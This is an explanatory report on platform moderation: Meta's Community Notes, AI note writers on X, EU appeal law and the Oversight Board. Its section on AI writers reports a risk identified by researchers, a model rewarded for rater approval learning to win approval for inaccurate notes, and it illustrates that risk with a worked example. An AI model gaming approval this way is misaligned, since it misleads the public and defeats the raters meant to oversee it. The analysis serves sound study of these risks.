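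The Board advised Meta against introducing notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and urged it to delay them where it can't support the languages people use. Most of the Board's evidence came from X, because Meta gave it only summary figures about its own system, so its warnings about Meta's notes are reasonable predictions rather than findings.

### Notes or fact-checkers

The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, but it doubted that notes could be Meta's main answer to harmful misinformation. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, welcomed the Board's view. It reported that 900 notes became visible in the United States in the first six months of Meta's programme, while fact-checkers' work let Meta label about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over a similar period.

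By September 2026, Meta's programme had grown to more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Over 200 million Americans saw a note that July. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that Meta labelled in the EU during 2025.

That is a ratio of about a thousand to one, but it doesn't mean that fact-checkers judged a thousand times as many claims. Once fact-checkers have rated a claim, Meta's software can label every matching post it finds, whereas each post needs its own note, even if it is a copy. The comparison shows how much reach notes lose by working one post at a time. Meta could presumably let software copy a successful note to identical posts, though a note that fits one post may be wrong for another with a different caption.

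Fact-checkers have a financial interest in this argument, since Meta pays many of them. The Board had previously found that they never review the overwhelming majority of the content in their queues.

The best argument for notes is that people who would dismiss an expert may accept a note. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and Republicans were much more likely to think so. An accurate label does little good if the people who most need it ignore it. The Oversight Board cites research in which people found notes more trustworthy than fact-checkers' misinformation flags.

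However, a note includes an explanation of what is wrong with a post, while a flag may show only that somebody has rated it false. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from the explanation, and experts can write explanations too. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Americans considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of users, though those juries decided whether to remove posts and didn't need support from both sides. EFCSN points out that, according to Meta, 95% of users don't click through to a post once it carries a fact-checker's warning. The warnings therefore affect behaviour, but people may avoid a post without trusting the fact-checker.

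Notes also depend on fact-checkers. The Board cites a study in which fact-checking organisations were the third most cited type of source in notes worldwide. If Meta stops paying for fact-checks, contributors will have fewer to cite, which would matter most in countries with little independent journalism. Ayalew and O'Sullivan object that notes shift the work of checking onto ordinary users, who must find the time and expertise to do it. On X, however, AI systems now write many of the notes.

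In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Venezuela and Nicaragua. It wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, asked Meta not to use the test as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers.

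The Board had asked Meta to submit, every six months, its criteria for choosing countries. Meta promised to do this in part in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June. On 10 September the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said they had not received the first report, and that some of the 16 countries certainly had the risk factors they had described. They urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

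Meta has also told the Board that it will publish data comparable to X's, including the full text of notes and their ratings. As of November, it offered only a page of about 40 recent notes a day, and Mantzarlis had to collect the rest from a data feed behind that page. The feed leaves out hidden notes, so outsiders can't tell how many accurate notes the algorithm rejects.

The Latin American test could provide much better evidence. Contributors there are writing notes that the public can't yet see, while fact-checkers continue to work in the same countries. For a sample of false posts, Meta could measure what share of views came after a fact-checker's label appeared and what share would have come after an accurate note reached Helpful status. Mündges points out that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

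## When AI writes the notes and people rate them

AI programs now propose many of the notes on X, and human raters decide which ones the public sees. This is the clearest working example of such an arrangement, and it shows how much of the outcome the AI can determine before anyone votes.

### The plan and its risks

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and language models both write notes. Every note would enter the same pool, and only people would rate them. The researchers, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, believe that trust in a note depends much more on who evaluates it than on who drafted it.

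Developers would also use the ratings to train the AI writers. One model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft, and software would apply the bridging formula to those predictions to estimate the draft's helpfulness score. Developers would reward the writing model for drafts with high predicted scores. Li and colleagues call this "reinforcement learning from community feedback".

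Li and colleagues warned of several risks. A model rewarded for approval may learn to persuade raters with notes that are wrong. Human writers, and then raters, may lose interest once software does most of the writing. Notes may converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and there may be more of them than volunteers can rate. As a partial remedy for persuasive errors, the researchers suggested having one AI system argue for a note and another argue against it in front of the rater.

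### How an AI writer earns its quota

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025, through an interface open to outside developers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by X's own engineers, describes how the system worked in June 2026.

Users' requests determine which posts an AI writer can see. Someone can request a note directly, or reply to a post by asking X's chatbot a question such as "@grok is this true?" One such reply can put a post into the largest of four feeds, which received about 24,000 posts a day. As requests accumulate, the post moves into smaller feeds. The smallest received about 430 posts a day and had the highest concentration of posts that would end up with a Helpful note, but the median age of its posts was more than ten hours, compared with three hours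 in the largest feed.

A new AI writer must pass three automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will think each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion, and enough of the notes must score well. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published a note for rating.

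After that, the daily quota depends mainly on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes counted

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would do badly under this system. On a comparable set of notes, 10.4% of theirs reached Helpful status and 9.0% were rated not helpful. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer five notes a day.

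### X's own writer

The largest user of the interface is the Community Writer, which X runs through several accounts. It works in four stages.

1. **Choosing posts.** A model trained on which past posts received Helpful notes estimates each new post's chances. It passed 17% of the posts in the largest feed.
2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each, or decline to write one. X trained one version specifically on what raters had found helpful.
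3. **Filtering.** Software picks the best draft from each version. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to reach Helpful status, that repeat a recent failure, or whose sources don't match the picture or video in the post.
4. **Withdrawing.** Every 60 seconds the software checks the ratings on its published notes and deletes those it expects to fail. It can do this after three ratings if it is highly confident, and otherwise after five. It knows roughly which viewpoints the ratings came from and what reasons the raters gave.

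Over four weeks in June, the Community Writer drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted about 40,000 notes, of which about 3,600 reached Helpful status. The software therefore discarded roughly five in six drafts before any rater could see them.

The Community Writer accounted for 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, but received only 22% of the ratings. It produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as everyone else combined. Early deletion explains part of this, because people stop rating a note once it is deleted.

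Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI writing adds to human writing, and that people saw no need to propose alternatives on the posts with only AI notes. But some people may not have seen those posts, or may have given up on writing a note because an AI note was already there.

The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. According to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, X's six accounts wrote 55% of all Helpful notes in September 2026. So for every 100 Helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, there were about 186 a year later. X's software wrote about 102 of these, and everyone else wrote about 84. The two sources cover slightly different dates, and the news differs from year to year, but these figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human notes as well as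 increasing the total.

The number of notes people proposed stayed between 54,000 and 70,000 a month until at least March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Either people have written fewer notes since then, or a smaller share of their notes now succeeds.

### What raters think of AI notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and together the notes received 108,169 ratings.

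Only 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. But the AI notes were at a disadvantage because the software had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and X's formula tends to give lower scores to notes with few ratings.

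Li and Bakker therefore also analysed individual ratings, on X's scale from 0 to 1. Raters near the political centre gave human notes about 0.79 on average and AI notes about 0.10 more. The difference depended on the rater's viewpoint, f, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage is still about 0.10 at f = −0.5, but it nearly disappears on the right. It is only 0.01 at f = +0.5, and beyond about 0.55 the equation predicts that raters prefer human notes. This matters because a note needs support from both sides. Li and Bakker describe the advantage as extending across the political spectrum, which is true of their group averages but not of the equation's predictions. One possible reason for the drop on the right is that the AI cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes much more often than people did.

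The researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of AI notes would have reached Helpful status (2.40%, against 1.89% of human notes), but that difference was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that raters like AI notes at least as much as human ones when both get the same exposure, but weak evidence that equal exposure would lead to many more AI notes being displayed.

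The AI's characteristic fault was correcting posts that didn't need it. When raters had reservations about a note, they marked 36.6% of AI notes and 25.7% of human notes "not needed". In the AI's case, this was often because it had taken a joke literally. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

R Street Institute found the opposite result for Helpful status, which 18.0% of AI notes reached, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Its comparison covered all notes on X, including human notes on obscure posts that few raters see, while AI writers could choose only from posts that users had asked about. R Street's figures therefore make AI writers look better than they should, while Li and Bakker's unadjusted figures make them look worse.

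### Notes that people help to revise

Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that in February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and contributors improve through ratings and written suggestions. Raters still decide whether the public sees the note, but the software selects which suggestions to adopt.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Final versions scored higher for helpfulness than first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. The software adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about editing, but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement.

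The software also rarely adopted comments about whether the post needed a note at all, which made up 21% of suggestions. When it did adopt one, the next version's helpfulness score tended to rise by 0.086 more than after other revisions, about the same gain as from a challenge to the note's main claim. This result comes from only 285 revisions, and the few comments the software adopted may have been unusually good. But unnecessary notes are the AI's main weakness, so some of the comments that would improve its output most may be going unused.

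Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A shortage of raters probably explains much of this gap. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Collaborative notes did reach neglected posts, since 76.5% of the posts that received one had no other note.

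### The power to approve and the power to choose

Miller and colleagues say that human contributors remain the "ultimate authority". This is true of the notes that appear. No AI note reaches the public unless people who usually disagree approve it, and raters don't approve notes automatically. Only about one in eleven of the Community Writer's submissions succeeds, though many of the others fail for lack of ratings. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note, written during Donald Trump's second term, that said his presidency had ended in 2021. Raters kept it off the site. Users' requests also fill the feeds, and people can still write about any post they like.

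Raters have much less influence over which notes they see. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts that later had a Helpful note by a human writer. After the Community Writer's model chose the promising posts, that share fell to 55.8%, so the model had set aside about a quarter of those posts in the feed. Some could return through a smaller feed, and people covered them anyway. But if the model wrongly skips a post and nobody else writes about it, no rating will reveal the mistake.

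The quota also rewards AI writers for avoiding divisive subjects. Suppose 20 in every 100 of a writer's notes reach Helpful status and none are rated not helpful, so it may publish 500 a day. If it then devotes half its notes to election rumours, where only five in 100 succeed, its overall hit rate falls to 12.5% and its quota to 125 notes a day, however damaging the rumours are.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes one such rumour. After the Los Angeles mayoral election, influential accounts claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press and the state's governor disputed this, and human and AI writers proposed notes, but none of the notes won enough agreement to appear. NewsGuard found that nearly all the false midterm posts it had collected had no note, although AI writers were already producing most of the Helpful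 notes on X by then.

Even so, AI may be better at bridging political divides than the average human writer. R Street found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. The 15.8% is still below the AI writers' overall rate, so the incentive to prefer easier subjects remains.

It therefore also matters who runs the software. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and worried that the way these were set up was determining which languages and topics the notes covered. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes showed that people valued them. At the time, the contributors looked like hobbyists and researchers. In October DiResta pointed out that X itself operated the accounts behind most of the published AI notes, and so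 had taken back much of the power it had given to users.

Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as any other AI writer. X has also published its code and prompts, so outsiders can check them for bias. But other writers are still at a disadvantage under the same rules. DiResta's program would have to pay to search posts on X or to use Grok, and many state and local government websites block it. X can afford to draft hundreds of thousands of notes, and its success gives it access to ratings as they arrive.

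### Three ratings

Volunteers have too little attention to rate every note, so some kind of selection is unavoidable. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes lack enough ratings for a verdict. R Street counted 277,282 times that raters marked an AI note as unnecessary, and estimated that this took them about 6,900 hours. Deleting weak notes early spares people some of that work.

Deleting notes this early is also less risky than it sounds. If nine in ten raters would approve a note, three raters chosen at random would all reject it only once in 1,000 times. But the first raters may not be typical. If they are the post author's keenest supporters, and half of such people would reject even a good note, all three will reject it one time in eight. The deletion model can partly allow for this because it uses data on the raters' general viewpoints. But once it has deleted a note, later raters can't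 show that the deletion was a mistake.

### Approval without accuracy

The most serious risk Li and colleagues identified is that a writer could get better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. Suppose a program submits 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate. Raters approve 40% of the accurate notes and 10% of the inaccurate ones, so X displays 360 accurate notes and 10 inaccurate ones. The program then learns to write in a calmer tone and cite sources more convincingly, and raters begin to approve 30% of its inaccurate notes.

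| | Accurate notes displayed | Wrong notes displayed | Share of all notes displayed | Share of displayed notes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 360 | 10 | 37% | 2.7% |
| After | 360 | 30 | 39% | 7.7% |

The program's success rate has risen, and X would give it a larger quota if there were room for one, but the share of displayed notes that are wrong has nearly tripled. Approval from both sides gives little protection if the same polished writing persuades both. Raters may also trust a fluent note too readily, as reviewers sometimes do with an AI's verdict.

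It is unclear whether this is happening on X. Miller and colleagues judge their AI writer by how many of its notes reach Helpful status, and Li and Bakker's main results also depend on raters' opinions. Researchers found high accuracy in notes on COVID-19 vaccines, but people wrote those notes before AI writers joined. Li and Bakker's analysis of sources is partly reassuring because the AI cited outlets with somewhat better reliability ratings than people did, but a note can misreport a good source.

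A wrong note can do harm even without raters' approval. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The clip was new, and raters never approved the note. But contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted, according to CJR. The more drafts AI writers submit, the more often this could happen.

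X could test how well its software predicts ratings by submitting a random 1% of the drafts it now rejects. In June that would have meant about 2,000 extra notes and, at ten ratings each, 20,000 ratings, less than half a percent of what contributors typically gave in a month during the period R Street studied. X could also keep a random share of the notes it is about to delete. It has already randomised one step, allowing a second Grok note on a random 10% of posts in June. To measure accuracy, though, it would need people outside the rating system to check a random sample of displayed notes without knowing whether a person or a program had written them.

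## Appeals, outside review and who answers for mistakes

Random samples can show a platform how often its system makes mistakes, but they don't restore posts that were wrongly removed. To get a post back, a user has to find out that it was removed, learn why, and reach someone who can reverse the decision. EU law gives users rights at each of these stages, while in many other places users depend on what the company chooses to offer.

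### From notice to outside review

Facebook removed a nude photograph by an artist in Czechia, even though blurring hid both nipples in line with Meta's rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) includes the case. The Digital Services Act provided the photographer's remedies.

Article 17 of the Act requires a platform to send a clear and specific statement of reasons by the date a restriction begins. The statement must give the facts, the law or rule the platform relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty covers demotion, lost advertising income and suspended accounts as well as removals. It doesn't cover bulk commercial spam.

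A label that leaves a post's reach unchanged may fall outside article 17, because it doesn't restrict visibility. The article also covers only restrictions on content that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, so a company might argue that it doesn't have to explain why it demoted a post that its terms allow.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that stayed up can complain too. The text published by the Council of the EU requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Software can therefore make the first decision alone, but not the decision on appeal. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) concludes that EU rules in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight.

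The article doesn't specify how long the qualified person must spend on a complaint, or require them to read the post. Someone who oversees software that handles thousands of appeals might arguably meet the requirement. Small companies are exempt.

Under article 21, a user can then choose an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. Platforms must engage with the body in good faith but need not obey its decision. The user can go to court at any stage.

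Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, found that the photograph complied with Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. Another case concerned a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to alter a newsreader's words about Russian missiles. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

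Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to the public database, without personal data. The entries don't include the posts, so outsiders can count the decisions but not check whether they were right. The same article also requires platforms to publish the share of outside bodies' decisions they carry out. Appeals Centre Europe says it still doesn't get consistent information about this.

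### Two and a half years in court

In October 2023 X's software flagged a post by Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, as a possible breach of the company's policy on child abuse. X then made his account harder to find without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning. He found out only when other users said they couldn't find his account, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

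X argued that article 17 didn't apply because the restriction affected a whole account, not a specific post. The Amsterdam District Court disagreed in July 2024 and awarded Mekić damages. Leerssen believes this was the first award of damages under the Act (*The DSA's first shadow banning case*, 2024).

Mekić also relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

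The European Audiovisual Observatory records that a day before the damages award, the same court had ordered X to comply with Mekić's requests for data or pay €4,000 a day. X appealed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026), the appeal judges ordered extensive disclosure on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after a temporary restriction.

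A court in Ghent reached a similar result against Meta. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* explains that Meta had broken the GDPR by not disclosing its use of automated decision-making, the logic behind it or its likely consequences. But the court held that the user couldn't invoke freedom of expression directly against a private company. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that this right could matter only indirectly, for example through Meta's duty to perform its contracts in good faith. These cases suggest that courts are more willing to enforce a duty to explain a restriction than a right to be heard on a particular platform.

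Article 22 has two weaknesses for moderation. Removing one joke probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, though hiding a professional's account may. A company can also argue that a decision wasn't solely automated because a person took part. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That case concerned lending, but a platform might be in the same position if its moderators almost always follow the software's score.

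### The AI Act mostly misses moderation

The EU's AI Act describes human oversight in much more detail. Once article 14 applies, providers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that these duties apply to high-risk systems.

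Ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, education, policing and border control. The closest entry covers AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. A platform that demotes false claims about polling stations would probably be right to answer that it intends to enforce its rules. Under the regulator's guidance, systems that profile people are always high-risk, but this only removes exceptions for systems in the listed areas. Article 14's requirement to design for human oversight will therefore apply to a firm that uses software to reject job applicants, but generally not to a platform that uses software to remove posts.

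### The United States

American law gives users no general right to reasons, an appeal or a human decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It also protects them when they act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. The First Amendment protects many of their editorial choices, as the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

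The Texas and Florida laws in that case would have required platforms to explain removals, and the Texas law also required an appeals process. The Court left open whether those duties were constitutional. Congress has legislated for one kind of victim through the Take It Down Act (2025), which gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. The Act provides no appeal for someone whose lawful picture a platform removes by mistake.

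A serious argument for the American position is that a state that can demand an explanation for every editorial decision has a new way to put pressure on publishers, and that a small forum couldn't afford to write them all. On the first concern, the EU requires reasons but doesn't dictate the platform's rules, which seems a reasonable compromise so long as regulators don't use the reasons to punish lawful choices. It meets the second concern only partly, because it exempts small companies from the duties on appeals and outside bodies but still requires them to give reasons under article 17. Large companies also offer appeals to Americans voluntarily, so the EU and the US differ less in practice than in law, but a company can withdraw a voluntary appeal whenever it likes.

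### What the appeal figures mean

Users in the EU challenge a great many decisions, and a substantial share of those challenges succeed. The figures below come from Appeals Centre Europe and from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | About two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
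| Outside bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% |

These percentages don't show how often platforms are wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly.

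| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 50 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 90 | 80 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 36% | 20% |
| Actual error rate | 10% | 20% |

Platform B makes twice as many mistakes as Platform A but has a lower reversal rate on appeal, perhaps because it hides the appeal form or offers it in too few languages. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a low reversal rate may mean only that they defer to the software.

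Appeals are also rare. The EU's database lists 3.8 billion decisions for 180 days. If that rate is typical of earlier periods, platforms made about 15 billion decisions in two years, and users appealed roughly 1% of them. The nearly 50 million reversals would then be about 0.3% of all decisions. This is roughly a minimum for the error rate, since nobody checked most of the decisions that users didn't appeal.

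Selection is even stronger at Appeals Centre Europe. It overturned 63% of the platform decisions it reviewed that had left reported posts up. But more than 1,000 of those roughly 2,100 cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or for better reporting on minorities. They know the rules well and presumably send in clear violations. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Those rulings are still good evidence that platforms miss a lot of hate speech in Slovak, the language of most of digiQ's examples.

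The Centre ruled for the user by default in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions (72%), because it couldn't review content that the platform hadn't supplied. Counting these rulings as platform mistakes would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Most default rulings concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. A default ruling does little for the user, because it doesn't bind the platform and the Centre hasn't assessed what the user did.

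Disputes about misinformation followed a different pattern, with the Centre upholding all 12 of the removals it reviewed and 214 of the 310 decisions to leave a post up. The Centre asks whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights, and some misinformation policies are narrow, so those 214 posts weren't necessarily true. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. So an outside reviewer can correct how Meta applies its rules, but Meta still writes them.

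### The Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board so that users could appeal further after going through the company's own appeals process. The Board began accepting cases in 2020 and chooses which to hear. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Meta also promises to apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context where technically feasible. The Board's policy recommendations aren't binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

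Meta reports that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility can end in a refusal, so the figure doesn't show how many recommendations led to changes.

Meta funds the Board through a trust, contributing $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, which protects the members. But the Board will eventually need more money, and it depends on Meta for information, as it did when it examined Community Notes.

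The Board hears too few cases to be a practical remedy for most people. In 2023 users sent it about 400,000 appeals and it issued just over 50 decisions, or about one for every 8,000 appeals. Meta's *Potentially Misleading AI Donation Campaign Video* (2026) describes case number 2026-044, which the Board selected on 23 July, so it still seems to take only dozens of cases a year. Its decisions are also slow, as the eleven months in the Pakistani case show.

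The Oversight Board can be useful as an investigator, because a single case lets it ask how a whole system works. One case concerned a fake nude image resembling an Indian public figure. The Board found that Meta had not added the image to the bank it uses to find copies, although it had added one resembling an American. Meta had relied on press reports to identify the American image, and there were none about the Indian one. Images of private individuals would rarely get any press coverage.

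The Board has also proposed that platforms using automated moderation tell users whether a person or a machine made a decision, and let them explain when they appeal that a post was a joke or a condemnation. Platforms should continually test how new systems affect the users most at risk, and not judge the systems mainly by results in English. Researchers from around the world should get data to check the effects. The Board is also concerned that software can issue several wrongful strikes against an account, and disable it, before anyone reads an appeal.

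Letting users add context is a good idea because it supplies facts that reviewers can't find in the post. Some people will lie about their intentions, but a reviewer can compare the explanation with the post. Meta has adopted a version of this practice. The Board has also begun to examine how Meta disables accounts, the area where Appeals Centre Europe gets the least cooperation.

### Who could correct the Kyiv label?

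On the night of 15 June 2026, a Russian drone struck the roof of the Dormition Cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery on UNESCO's World Heritage List. Paternoster and Thomas (2026) report in *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged* that false posts soon claimed photographers had been waiting on rooftops for the strike.

The news agency AFP, one of Meta's fact-checking partners, examined three pictures. Two supposedly showed the waiting photographers, and the third showed the cathedral in flames. Many Ukrainian outlets had published the third picture after a spokesman for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine shared it. All three appeared to contain a SynthID watermark, which suggests someone had used AI to make or edit them. The spokesman said someone had sent him the third picture during the attack and he didn't know it might be artificial.

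Facebook and Instagram began restricting posts that contained this picture. The label was partly justified, because the picture probably wasn't an authentic photograph, but the fire it illustrated was real. Rating the picture "Altered" would have misled fewer people than labeling a report of the attack "false information".

The labels, which cited AFP's fact-check, then spread to posts with authentic photographs and accurate reports. Meta ranked these posts lower, stopped recommending them and cut off some of their advertising income. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) reports that Nataliia Shknieieva, who had posted the news from Sydney, and other Ukrainians in Australia received notices that their posts were false. Some users suspected Facebook of deliberately hiding a Russian attack. The Kyiv Independent, whose own post Instagram had flagged,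 reports in *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026) that Meta blamed a technical error and removed the ratings.

Several people appeared to have some power over the label, but most of them couldn't have fixed it:

- The users could appeal or edit their posts. The church spokesman removed the suspect picture, but someone who had posted an authentic photograph had nothing to correct.
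- AFP could change its rating. Fact-checkers in Meta's programme accept appeals, and Myth Detector's *Circulated Footage Does Not Depict the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra* links to instructions for making one. But AFP's finding seems to have been sound. If AFP had withdrawn it, the fabricated pictures of photographers could have lost their labels too.
- An outside body in the EU could rule on the demotion. Appeals Centre Europe has accepted such disputes since March 2026, but only from people and organisations in the EU, which excludes Sydney and Kyiv. Its decisions take 65 days on average.
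- Meta could detach AFP's rating from posts it didn't fit, as it eventually did.

Meta told users in the notices that a fact-checker had found their posts false, so their complaints went to AFP. But the rating itself was correct, and only Meta could remove it from the posts it had been wrongly attached to. Meta's explanation, as the Kyiv Independent reports it, doesn't include how many posts were affected or what caused the error.

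The same kind of matching can also miss posts it should catch. In a case about a manipulated video, fact-checkers had rated similar posts "false", but Meta's system didn't apply those ratings to the video post, according to the Oversight Board. A user reported the post, and Meta closed the report without a review. A human reviewer rejected the user's appeal before the case reached the Board.

The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes another failure. AFP had identified a TikTok video of destruction in Haifa as AI-generated. A very similar video on Facebook received more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it, but neither Meta nor a fact-checker reviewed it before the case went to the Board. Meta then said the Facebook video broke no misinformation rule because it didn't directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

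Meta could repeat the Kyiv error less often by making its software match more strictly, but the software would then miss more copies. People could review a sample of matches whenever a rating suddenly spreads to thousands of posts. That would take far less work than checking every post, and would probably have exposed the Kyiv problem early.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Many people contributed to the Kyiv error. Someone made the picture, a cleric and several newsrooms shared it, AFP assessed it, and engineers built the matching software. When a result depends on many people's small contributions, it can be hard to find anyone who deserves blame for the whole. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

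In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harmful actions of machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine forms its own patterns from data, so its makers and operators can't fully predict or control it. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

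In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system may absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system and its owners. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took much of the blame for misunderstanding what was happening.

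The reviewer who rejected the appeal over the manipulated video could be in a similar position. If the screen didn't show that fact-checkers had rated similar posts false, and the next case was due in seconds, blaming the reviewer wouldn't fix the cause of the mistake. Ben Green made a related point about officials who sign off on an algorithm's output. But a reviewer who had the evidence, enough time and the authority to act, and didn't bother to look, deserves some blame.

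### Assigning responsibility in advance

Matthias's argument is strongest for single verdicts. Nobody at Meta can predict which posts its software will wrongly remove, but by the company's own precision figures, about eight or nine in every hundred removals will be mistakes. A company that runs a system with a known error rate has knowingly accepted those errors and can fairly be held responsible for them. The law similarly makes employers pay for harm that employees do at work, even if no manager could have foreseen the particular act.

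This reply doesn't fully close the gap, because a new kind of failure has no known rate. But a company can decide beforehand who must notice such failures, who can switch the system off, and who will compensate the people affected. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from other kinds of responsibility, such as the duty to explain a decision to the public, which someone can have even when nobody deserves blame.

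The person who has that duty needs enough power to carry it out. For ratings that spread automatically, this might be a manager who can suspend the matching, order a sample check and notify everyone affected. A manager without these powers would only take the blame for mistakes they could not stop or correct.

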